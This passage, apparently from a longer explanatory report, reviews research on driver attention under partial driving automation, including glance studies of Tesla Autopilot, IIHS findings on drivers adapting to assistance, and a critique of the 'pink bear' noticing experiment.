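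Other researchers have found something similar in Teslas. Morando and colleagues, as summarised by Ebel and colleagues, studied drivers' glances around the time they switched Autopilot off on highways. Glances down and towards the centre of the dashboard lasted 0.3 seconds longer on average with Autopilot on than in manual driving, and the share lasting more than two seconds was more than five times as high. Gaspar and Carney also found that single glances away from the road were longer when partial automation was on.

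None of this shows how often drivers look at a perception display. Ebel and colleagues measured glances only between a driver's first and last touch of the screen, when the driver was probably choosing music or using the map. Most eye trackers record only a broad zone, such as "centre stack" or "instrument cluster". In a Model 3, a glance recorded as "centre stack" could be at the perception display, the map or the music controls.

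The distinction matters because a driver who often checks the road picture can be misled by what it leaves out, while one choosing a song is only looking away from the road. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to record what the screen showed and where on it the driver was looking, to within a few centimetres.

Drivers also do more things unrelated to driving as they get used to assistance. In a month-long study, people using Volvo's Pilot Assist were much more likely to check their phones or eat than when they drove unassisted, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Some learned to do this while still satisfying the car's attention reminders. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers of a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control looked at or picked up their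 phones more as they grew used to the system, but did not text more often.

### The pink bear

A driver can look at the road and still not notice what is on it. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2021), in *Bears in our midst*, tested this with a giant pink teddy bear. Thirty-one people drove a Mercedes C300 alone on a Maryland interstate for about an hour. The bear wore a high-visibility jacket and was strapped to the back of a researcher's car, which overtook each driver three times and stayed two or three car lengths ahead for about 30 seconds each time. After the drive, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed anything odd about the vehicles ahead and, if they remembered the bear, how many times they had seen it.

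Eight people did not remember the bear, and only seven knew that it had passed three times. The table shows the average share of time people spent looking at each place.

| | Missed the bear (8 people) | Recalled it, but not the number of times (16) | Recalled all three times (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **While the bear was in view** | | | |
| Road straight ahead | 76.5% | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Edges of the road view, sides and side mirrors | 5.7% | 7.4% | 12.7% |
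| Instrument panel | 7.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Central screen | 8.2% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| **During the rest of the drive** | | | |
| Instrument panel | 7.8% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Central screen | 7.6% | 9.6% | 7.7% |

The people who missed the bear looked straight ahead for more than three-quarters of the time it was in view. A camera that checked only whether their eyes were on the road would have rated them highly. The people with the best recall looked around more.

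There is no sign that looking at the instrument panel made people miss the bear. Over the rest of the drive, those with the best recall looked at the panel most, in glances that averaged a little under a second. But the differences between groups are small compared with the variation within each group, and people may have looked at the panel to check their speed.

The researchers had divided the drivers by experience. Almost all regular users of Level 2 systems who drove with the system on remembered the bear. Drivers new to such systems remembered it less often, and least often when the system was on. Mueller and colleagues conclude that Level 2 assistance can improve awareness once drivers are familiar with it.

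No experienced users drove with the system off, so the experiment lacks the comparison needed to support that conclusion. Those users may have noticed the bear because the system freed their attention, or because they were more observant drivers anyway. The researchers also excluded five people who kept switching the system off when they were meant to leave it on. If those five were the least comfortable with it, excluding them may have made the system look better than it is. The result for newcomers is sounder, since some drove with the system on and others with it off, but each group had only ten people.

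### Do owners see more, or less?

The bear experiment gives some support to the 47 owners who said that Autopilot made them more aware, because they were experienced users and experienced users did well in the experiment. It also shows that drivers who look straight ahead less are not necessarily inattentive, since they may be checking the next lane. The longer glances at touchscreens are harder to explain as attention to the road.

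Owners' impressions are weak evidence either way, because people cannot report what they did not notice. The eight drivers who missed the bear had no reason to think they had missed anything until someone asked. Nordhoff and colleagues raise the same doubt about their participants, whose awareness may have fallen even though they reported that it had risen.

Both accounts can be true of the same driver. Assistance frees attention, and the driver can give it to the traffic or to a phone. Mueller and colleagues cite the researcher Mica Endsley, who drove a Tesla Model S for six months and reported being more aware of the road with Autopilot on. Endsley also called the system an "enabler" of bad habits at the wheel.

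Whether a driver sees a truck crossing the road depends more on the driver's longest lapse than on average attention. A driver who looks away for one second in every ten watches the road 90% of the time, while one who looks away for eight consecutive seconds in every hundred watches it 92% of the time. But if a truck is in view for only seven seconds before the car reaches it, the first driver will always have a chance to see it, while the second will be looking away for all seven seconds in about one of every hundred such encounters.
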